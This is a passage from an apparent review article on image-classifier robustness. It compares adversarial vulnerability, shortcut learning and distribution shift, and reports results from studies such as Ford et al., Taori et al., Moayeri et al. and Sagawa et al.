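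Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, come closer to equating non-robust features with shortcuts. They extracted robust and non-robust features from networks trained with labels and tested whether three methods that learn without labels, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, could also use them. For each method, they divided the accuracy reached with the extracted features by the accuracy reached with the original images. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they work under one way of training but not others.

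That is a different sense of "shortcut", because it concerns the training method rather than the designers' intentions. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to the meaningless patches used in backdoor attacks. But such a patch predicts nothing in ordinary test images, whereas a network that learned from the alterations in the relabelling experiment classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

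Adversarial examples and shortcuts therefore overlap but are not the same. A network can be vulnerable without using a shortcut. With the adversarial squares, brightness is the intended feature, and the vulnerability comes from fitting wrong labels. A shortcut can also be hard to attack, like the large, dark signature on the waterbird photographs, and such features can even raise robust accuracy. The two coincide when an attack reverses a feature that predicts the label but that the designers do not want the model to use. The relabelling experiment shows that attacks often reverse predictive features, but not which of those features the designers would reject.

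## Is an adversarial attack an extreme distribution shift?

Treating an attack as a kind of distribution shift is another way to merge two of the failures. Altered inputs follow a different distribution from the training data, and the attacker chooses the alterations that cause the most errors. Adversarial error would then be error under the worst possible shift. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, classify attacks as shifts of this kind, in which changes to the deployment data make the model err.

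Supporters of this view also attribute both kinds of failure to a model's reliance on superficial patterns in its training data. Fog or a new camera may disturb those patterns by chance, while an attacker disturbs them deliberately. If this view is right, adversarial examples need no separate explanation, and researchers should test models on many kinds of change instead of concentrating on tiny alterations to pixels.

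### A shared formula

The mathematical case for this view rests on a formula that covers both problems. Let $D(P,Q)$ be some measure of the distance between two distributions, and let $\rho$ be the largest distance allowed. The worst-case error of a model $f$ is its largest expected loss over all distributions $Q$ within that distance of $P$:

$$\sup_{Q:\;D(P,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

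Distributionally robust optimisation is the search for a model that minimises this quantity. The meaning of the formula depends on the choice of distance.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples in $P$ must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. The paper allows inputs to move but not labels. One version of the distance counts only the longest move, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every input move by up to $\varepsilon$. With this version, the formula gives the robust error that attacks such as PGD try to reach. The error on any permitted $Q$ cannot exceed the robust error, because $Q$ consists of examples from $P$ moved by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker reaches the robust error by replacing each input with its worst permitted alteration.

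Another version limits the average move, which gives the attacker more freedom. Suppose four images lie at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 from the nearest error. If each image can move by at most 0.3, the attacker can make the model misclassify two of them. If only the average move has to stay within 0.3, the moves can total 1.2, which is enough to make the model misclassify three. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a Wasserstein distance to derive a form of adversarial training with statistical guarantees.

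With other distances, the formula describes a re-weighting of the existing data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied $f$-divergences, a family of measures that compare how probable each example is under the two distributions. With these measures, $Q$ must give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under $P$, so the worst-case $Q$ can make existing examples more or less common but cannot contain new inputs.

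Hu and colleagues proved that under the 0-or-1 loss, models rank in the same order by this kind of worst-case error as by ordinary error, unless the worst-case error reaches 100%. This is because the worst re-weighting moves probability from correct answers to errors, and how much it can move depends only on how common errors are in the original data.

A third option is to re-weight whole groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) lets $Q$ be any mixture of predefined groups. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest error. One minus this error is the worst-group accuracy.

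The two rules from the earlier waterbird example illustrate how much the choice matters.

| Permitted change | Error of the background rule | Error of the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| Any photograph can become up to five times as common | 25% | 50% |
| Any mixture of matching and mismatched photographs | 100% | 10% |

The shortcut does better under free re-weighting, but re-weighting by group exposes its failures. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in a trained network, which was 97.3% accurate on average on their Waterbirds dataset but 60.0% on the worst group. Neither re-weighting calculation measures how the rules would perform under attack.

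Models of the two concentric spheres show the opposite pattern. If a model misclassifies one random point in 10 million, making some points up to five times as common raises its error rate to at most five in 10 million. But most points lie very close to one the model misclassifies, so an attacker who can move points slightly will succeed most of the time.

Researchers can use the formula to describe an attack as a worst-case shift, but only with a distance that allows the inputs themselves to change. The formula also covers changes that have little in common with an attack, and a model can withstand one kind of change while failing under another. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines two kinds, considering the worst mixture of groups when the distribution within each group may also change.

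### The argument from noise

Adding random noise to images is a synthetic distribution shift, and it causes image classifiers to make mistakes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the rate of these mistakes is enough to predict how close the nearest adversarial example will be.

Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Now add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Noise parallel to the boundary makes no difference. In the direction that leads straight to the boundary, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If the original image is at distance $d$ from the boundary, the noise carries it across with probability

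$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ away from the original image. The noise is much longer because it adds up over all the pixel values. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ values, or about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore nearly 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

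Reducing the error rate in noise to one in a million still leaves the boundary only 0.48 away, about twice the previous distance. In the sensor example, the boundary is only 5 away from an average set of readings, while the noise has a typical length of 100.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. One exception was a photograph of a panda, for which the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting one particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, but an attack targeting any wrong label found one at 0.024.

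The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality doesn't require a flat boundary and holds for an error region of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the original image. If a model errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For example, if the error rate is 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, but the original image could be farther away.

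Ford and colleagues report one such exception, an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. It withstood small alterations better than an ordinary network but was no better at classifying noisy digits.

The argument gives a good reason to expect adversarial examples in any image classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images. Both kinds of error come from the same set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The error rate in noise depends on what share of noisy images fall in that set, while adversarial error depends on how close the set comes to ordinary images.

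However, the argument connects attacks with Gaussian noise, not with distribution shift in general. Other shifts, such as a new hospital or a change in the definition of a disease, do not add independent noise to every pixel. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) found that robustness to attacks hardly predicted robustness to the shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

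### How attacks differ from other shifts

A hospital's new scanner produces the same images whichever model reads them. But attackers, like spammers, adapt to the model in use, so retraining the model changes the distribution of attacked images.

A tester can save the altered images and use them as a fixed test for other models. The saved images are then an ordinary synthetic shift, and they usually cause fewer errors in those models than a direct attack would. Mądry and colleagues found this with their CIFAR-10 network.

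A change in the data can depend on the model without being an attack, because an attack also involves a search for inputs that the model gets wrong. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to help decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. Patients who distrust algorithms might go elsewhere, so using the model would change its own data even though nobody had searched for its errors. People who make small financial transactions to improve their credit scores are closer to attackers, since they look for inputs that change a model's decision.

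An adversarial search can find errors that would almost never occur otherwise. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and adversarial errors in a controlled image task where training approximated having unlimited data. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, and the model's mistakes on them were often obvious.

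When Kindermans and Staats restricted the search to images that their task could actually produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the original errors were therefore on images that the task could not produce, and re-weighting the data could not make those images more common. This result does not hold for every task, and the concentric spheres are a counterexample.

Attacks and fixed shifts also require different evidence. To measure accuracy under a fixed shift, a tester averages the model's results over labelled examples from the new distribution. An attack depends on the worst case, which random examples can easily miss. If a model errs on one noisy copy of an image in a million, a test on 1,000 copies will almost certainly find no error. Yet if the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$ and the decision boundary is flat, there is an error 0.48 away from the image.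 The tester has to search for such an error deliberately, and can rule it out only with a certificate, which is a proof that the model makes no errors within a given distance of the image.

It is reasonable to call the result of an attack a distribution shift, because the model receives different data. But the vulnerability is not a shift, because it exists before anyone attacks, while the data are unchanged.

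### Natural images chosen for their errors

The distinction is harder to apply when researchers look for a model's errors among unedited images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. They downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and tested them on two versions of the ResNet-50 network. They discarded a photograph if either version recognised the object in any of ten crops or gave the correct label a confidence above 15%.

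Hendrycks and colleagues also limited how often the same mistake could appear, then chose clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and from those they selected 80.

People could label an estimated 90% of the final set correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, although ordinary classifiers usually scored at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs from the same categories. Other architectures of the time also did badly, including a vision transformer that scored 28.2%.

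ImageNet-A clearly has a different distribution from ImageNet. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between image collections, was 50.4 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation images, and about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images.

The size of the drop in accuracy partly depends on which model was used to filter the images. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50, the model used to filter ImageNet-A, scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A. They found no such change in slope for test sets collected without removing the images a model classified correctly.

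Despite the paper's title, these photographs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody altered them. ImageNet-A is a natural shift, collected in an unusual way that amounts to an extreme re-weighting towards one network's errors. Its scores do not measure how often a model would fail on photographs from the web, because the test leaves out everything the filter removed, including 89% of the dragonfly photographs.

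Video provides a different kind of natural worst case. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked a random frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, which covers about 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers removed frames that looked noticeably different from the chosen one. A model then got credit for a video only if it was right on every remaining frame:

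$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{b\in\mathcal{N}(a_i)}\;\ell(f(b),y_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the chosen frame of video $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$ is the set of similar frames, and $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss. On the 1,109 videos from one source, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 67.5% of the chosen frames but only 52.5% of the worst frames. On the other 2,030 videos, the figures were 57.0% and 43.8%.

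Taori and colleagues classify this drop as a natural distribution shift. But because Shankar and colleagues chose the original frames at random, the neighbouring frames should be about equally difficult on average. The drop comes from counting the worst of about 20 frames. If a model erred on 2% of frames and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in a third of all sets of 20. (In real video, errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the effect is smaller.)

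The worst-frame score is therefore a form of robust accuracy. Shankar and colleagues note that it would equal the usual adversarial measure if $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$ contained every image within a fixed distance of the chosen frame. But the failures can occur without an attacker, because a car that classifies every frame from its camera will encounter the worst ones in normal driving.

| Test | Same images for every model? | Edited images? | Search for errors? | What it measures |
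|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Yes | No | No | Accuracy under a natural shift |
| ImageNet-A | Yes | No | Yes, using ResNet-50 | Accuracy under a natural shift towards one network's errors |
| Worst video frame | No | No | Yes, using the tested model | Robust accuracy over natural alternatives |
| Saved adversarial images | Yes | Yes | Yes, using another model | Accuracy under a synthetic shift |
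| PGD attack on the tested model | No | Yes | Yes, using the tested model | Upper bound on robust accuracy |

### Robustness to a specified change

Freiesleben and Grote offer a definition that covers all of these tests without treating them as equivalent. They argue that calling a model robust is incomplete without four pieces of information. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as accuracy, and the modifier is the thing that may change, such as the data in deployment. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much the target may vary. If $T$ is the target and $T_m$ is its value after the modifier changes to $m$, robustness means that

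$$|T_m - T| \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } m \text{ in the domain}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

In the invented hospital example, the target is the X-ray model's accuracy of 92%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the model is not robust to the move to the new hospital, where its accuracy is 70%, or to the attack, which reduces its accuracy to 3%. If engineers removed its dependence on the scanner marker, the model might become robust to the move but remain vulnerable to the attack. Freiesleben and Grote can call both changes shifts because both affect the data in deployment, but evidence about one domain does not establish robustness in the other.

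Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness gives every change in the domain equal importance, however unlikely. They contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights possible situations by their probability. A rare situation can therefore make a model non-robust while hardly affecting its expected accuracy. This makes the choice of domain very important, and they argue that it must depend on the application, since some distribution will always make a model fail.

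*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) proposes using the philosophical theory of knowledge to decide which changes matter. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and the time happens to be 8:14. They have a true belief about the time but do not know the time, because the same clock would have misled them a minute later. According to the safety condition, a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers express this in terms of possible worlds, requiring the belief to be true in all nearby worlds where the person still holds it.

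Vandenburgh applies the condition to a model that detects COVID-19 but mistakes SARS for it. This mistake is a remote possibility in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but in a hospital with many, even a correct diagnosis of COVID-19 does not provide knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS. The case has the same structure as a well-known philosophical example in which a driver sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The driver does not know that it is a barn, because they could easily have been looking at a fake.

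On this account, an attack is usually a remote possibility, so a model's vulnerability to one does not by itself make its answers untrustworthy. People likewise learn from testimony even though a skilled liar could deceive them. This changes if attacks become common, because even a correct answer about an unaltered image could then easily have been wrong.

Vandenburgh also explains why the distance limits in threat models are a poor guide to which possibilities are nearby. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side, and the X-ray might then differ greatly pixel by pixel. In most hospitals, a hacker is very unlikely to replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, but the pixel distance between the copy and the sick patient's X-ray would be zero.

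Under the safety condition, then, whether a model needs adversarial robustness depends on where it operates. A hospital may be able to protect a vulnerable model by keeping attackers out of its records. Vandenburgh acknowledges that this is much harder on social media, where the operators of automated accounts control what they post and have reason to keep looking for ways to avoid detection.

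## Whether a remedy for one failure helps with the others

If two kinds of failure have the same cause, a training method that removes the cause should reduce both. Researchers can therefore use remedies to test whether the three failures are related. The results can be hard to interpret because a remedy usually changes several things about a model. Adversarial training, for instance, makes a model less vulnerable to small alterations but also less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the lost accuracy can hide an improvement in the other failures.

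### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

To separate the two effects, they compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy, which closely predicts accuracy on many shifted tests. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard and shifted tests, and let $\beta$ be the trend fitted to models trained without any robustness method. The effective robustness of $f$ is its accuracy on the shifted test beyond what the trend predicts:

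$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually score 65% on the shifted test, and those with 90% usually score 76%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 10 points, and the second has none.

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted test when the method is applied to it. If the first model were a modified version of the second, its relative robustness would be −1 point.

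### From synthetic changes to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. Eighty-six of the models used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special image transformations.

Robustness to synthetic changes hardly carried over to ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection process. Among models with non-standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions was a better predictor. Models that coped well with blur or changed brightness also tended to do better on new datasets, but training on blurred or brightened images gave no substantial effective robustness on those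 datasets.

Adversarial training helped by one measure on the worst-frame video tests, which resemble an attack. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, so their answers changed less from frame to frame than their standard accuracy would predict. However, the relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary networks were still right more often on the worst frames.

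The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points on this set, so adversarial training can improve absolute accuracy under a natural shift. This may be because a painting changes an object's fine texture, and adversarial training makes a network rely less on that texture.

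### Noise, fog and fine detail

The link between attacks and random noise has better support. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks better at classifying noisy images, and training on noisy images moderately improved their resistance to attack. Both results fit their argument that errors under attack and errors under noise are linked. But both kinds of training made networks worse at handling fog and low contrast.

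*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Random noise contains much more high-frequency content than a typical photograph, while fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

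Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The table shows some of the averages. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
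| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9 points on clean images but by 17 points in fog, so the drop on clean images explains only part of the drop in fog. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy even more under the most severe corruptions, from 85.7% to 55.3% at the lowest contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the densest fog.

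Other experiments by Yin and colleagues support the explanation. Adversarially trained networks withstood added high-frequency patterns much better than ordinary networks did, but had more than twice their error rate when the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies. Filtering fine detail out of the images also improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and contrast changes. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure, which other changes can disturb.

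Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, and it became worse at classifying foggy images. Its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Removing fine detail is also not enough to defend against attacks, because PGD alterations were spread over all frequencies against the ordinary network and concentrated in the low ones against the adversarially trained network.

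### Adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can make models use shortcuts more, depending on how the threat model limits the attacker. If adversarial vulnerability came from shortcuts, adversarial training should make models use them less.

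They analyse a linear model that predicts a number. The correct value depends only on the intended features, apart from random noise, but the shortcut features are correlated with the intended ones. A model with weights $\theta$ makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$. An attacker with a limit of $\varepsilon$ can move its prediction by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ and will move it in the direction that increases the error. The average squared error under attack is then

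$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\Big)^2$$

The type of limit determines how to measure the size of the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$. This size is the sum of the absolute weights for an $L_\infty$ limit, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an $L_2$ limit, and the largest absolute weight for an $L_1$ limit, which restricts the total of all the changes.

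Adversarial training has to balance accurate predictions, which keep $\sigma_\theta$ small, against small weights. Suppose there is one intended feature and one shortcut feature, and they are almost perfectly correlated. The three models in the table make nearly the same predictions on ordinary data. The last three columns show how far an attacker with $\varepsilon = 1$ can move each prediction.

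| Model | $L_1$ limit | $L_2$ limit | $L_\infty$ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 on the intended feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of 0.5 on each feature | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Weight of 0.33 on a shortcut feature with values three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If a model uses both features, an attacker under an $L_1$ or $L_2$ limit must divide a limited perturbation between them. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so spreading the weight doesn't help. The shortcut is then worth using only if its values are larger than those of the intended feature, because the same change disturbs it less.

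Simulations with two intended and three shortcut features agreed with this reasoning. As the $L_1$ or $L_2$ limit grew, adversarial training put more weight on the shortcut features. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When the researchers disturbed the correlations, performance dropped more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the intended ones. The analysis assumes that intended and shortcut features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits a background better than a tint that also covers the object.

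Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The networks covered two sizes of ResNet, two types of limit, and five values of each limit. One test used ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds, to measure the background gap. This is the accuracy on backgrounds from other pictures of the same class minus the accuracy on random backgrounds. A second test retrained only each network's last layer, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds in Waterbirds.

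| Networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | $L_2$ training | $L_\infty$ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest $L_2$ limit, random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The $L_2$ results are consistent enough to be good evidence that this training makes models rely more on backgrounds, but the $L_\infty$ results are about what one would expect if training had no consistent effect. In a larger type of network, Moayeri and colleagues found cases where $L_\infty$ training reduced reliance on backgrounds, which their theory does not explain.

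Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did. On artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, which keep the link between object and background, both kinds of network lost about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so backgrounds may not be the whole explanation.

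In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers with one intended and one shortcut feature, and tested them on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. When the shortcut and label were moderately correlated, small $L_\infty$ perturbations during training often improved accuracy. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the intended feature separated the classes more clearly than the shortcut did. If the shortcut separated them more clearly, both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perturbations could lower accuracy. The experiments used only two-dimensional artificial data, partly because nobody has a good way to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real photographs.

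### A shortcut that protects against attack

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding a shortcut to see whether it made networks more vulnerable. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most from five classes were redder and most from the other five were greener. In the strongest version, the tint matched the class group in 19 of 20 images. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same mix of tints.

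Accuracy rose as the tint became more reliable, both with and without an attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unaltered images. Changing the brightness instead of the colour gave a similar result.

The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker limited to the usual 8 steps could not remove it, so the network could still use the tint to rule out half the classes when the attack had disturbed everything else. The network would do badly if the tints were swapped. Removing this shortcut would help the network under such a shift but could lower its robust accuracy on tinted images.

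The experiment is artificial, but it refutes the general claim that using shortcuts makes a model easier to attack. Other shortcuts might still do so, such as faint patterns that a small alteration can reverse.

### Robust features on new tasks

Adversarial training can also produce features that are more useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image-classification tasks, once by training only a new last layer and once by retraining the whole network.

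| New task | Robust network, new last layer | Ordinary network, new last layer | Robust network, fully retrained | Ordinary network, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 60.1% | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| Aircraft | 44.2% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Flowers | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

The robust networks matched or beat the ordinary ones on nearly every task, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage was largest with a new last layer and on the small, low-resolution CIFAR images. The best strength of adversarial training varied widely between tasks, and Salman and colleagues chose it separately for each one. They used different training runs to choose the strength and to measure the final result.

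This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, because the two studies measured different things, although Moayeri and colleagues took their 20 networks from the collection that Salman and colleagues had published. Salman and colleagues gave each network labelled examples of the new task, so its last layer could learn which features to use there. Under distribution shift, a network gets no such examples and keeps its old rule. Features can therefore adapt well to new tasks even if the original rule, or a new last layer trained on biased data, relies too much on the background.

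### Remedies aimed at shortcuts

Group-based training tackles shortcuts directly. Designers first divide the training data into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The best-known method, Group DRO by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*).

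Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The earlier layers of a network compute features, and the last layer weights them to produce an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained in the ordinary way still learn the intended features even when they favour a shortcut. The fault in such networks is therefore mostly in how the last layer weights the features, and retraining that layer on data without the shortcut can correct the weights without changing the rest of the network.

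Both remedies require someone to identify the shortcut or collect data that lacks it. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that optimising for known groups gives no direct control over a group the designers left out. In the following invented example, the designers must choose between two rules but know only about groups A and B.

| | Group A (80% of data) | Group B (10%) | Group C (10%) | Average error |
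|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of rule 1 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Error of rule 2 | 10% | 12% | 25% | 11.7% |

Ordinary training selects rule 1. Group-based training on A and B selects rule 2, because its highest error on those groups is 12%, compared with 20% for rule 1. That choice raises the error on group C from 10% to 25%. If the designers had included group C, the same method would have selected rule 1.

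Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. It finds directions in an ordinary network's features along which low-confidence errors are concentrated, then learns a small correction to the output along those directions. Without group information, the method had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On hospital records from intensive care, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points over ordinary training. Without group labels, some older methods did substantially worse than ordinary training on a dataset of heart patients.

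Researchers can also use knowledge of the shift when they choose a method's settings. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) treats it as unrealistic to know in advance how the test data will differ, so it tunes every method by accuracy on ordinary validation data. It compares standard classifiers with generative ones, which model what the inputs of each class look like, on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds and online comments. Methods that do well when tuned on worst-group accuracy may do less well under this rule.

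Neither group-based training nor last-layer retraining is designed to stop an attacker. In the earlier sensor example, the most accurate rule uses only intended features and neglects no group, so group-based training has nothing to correct, but the rule is still vulnerable. Retraining the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so an alteration that distorts their features will still do so, although the new layer may give those features less weight. In their Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed so that adversarially trained networks would stay robust.

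### More varied training data

In the tests by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were usually small. On ImageNetV2, one network trained on 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 that the trend predicted. But on ImageNet-R, where the images look much less like ordinary photographs, additional data produced as much as 29.1 points of effective robustness.

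The amount of data does not seem to matter most. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of categories did not change it either. A random part of a dataset contains roughly the same kinds of images as the whole, so these experiments are consistent with new kinds of images helping and more of the same kind not helping. They do not prove this, because more of the same kind might help only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

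Varied training data could weaken a shortcut, since grass is a poor cue for cows if the training set also shows cows on beaches and in barns. It could also remove the shift by including images like those in the new setting. If it only removes the shift, the model may rely on the same features as before and still fail in a setting that the training data do not cover.

The two explanations are hard to separate for CLIP and similar models. CLIP's good results on smoothed and shuffled images fit the idea that it relies less on any single cue. But *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* suggests that CLIP may already have trained on the benchmark images or similar ones. Effective robustness cannot settle the question, because its baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet, for which ImageNetV2 or a set of drawings is a shift. ImageNet is another test set for CLIP, so a small gap between its scores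 on ImageNet and on those sets does not show that it would do well on images unlike its own training data. A fair test of training-data diversity would change only the images and keep the model and training method the same.

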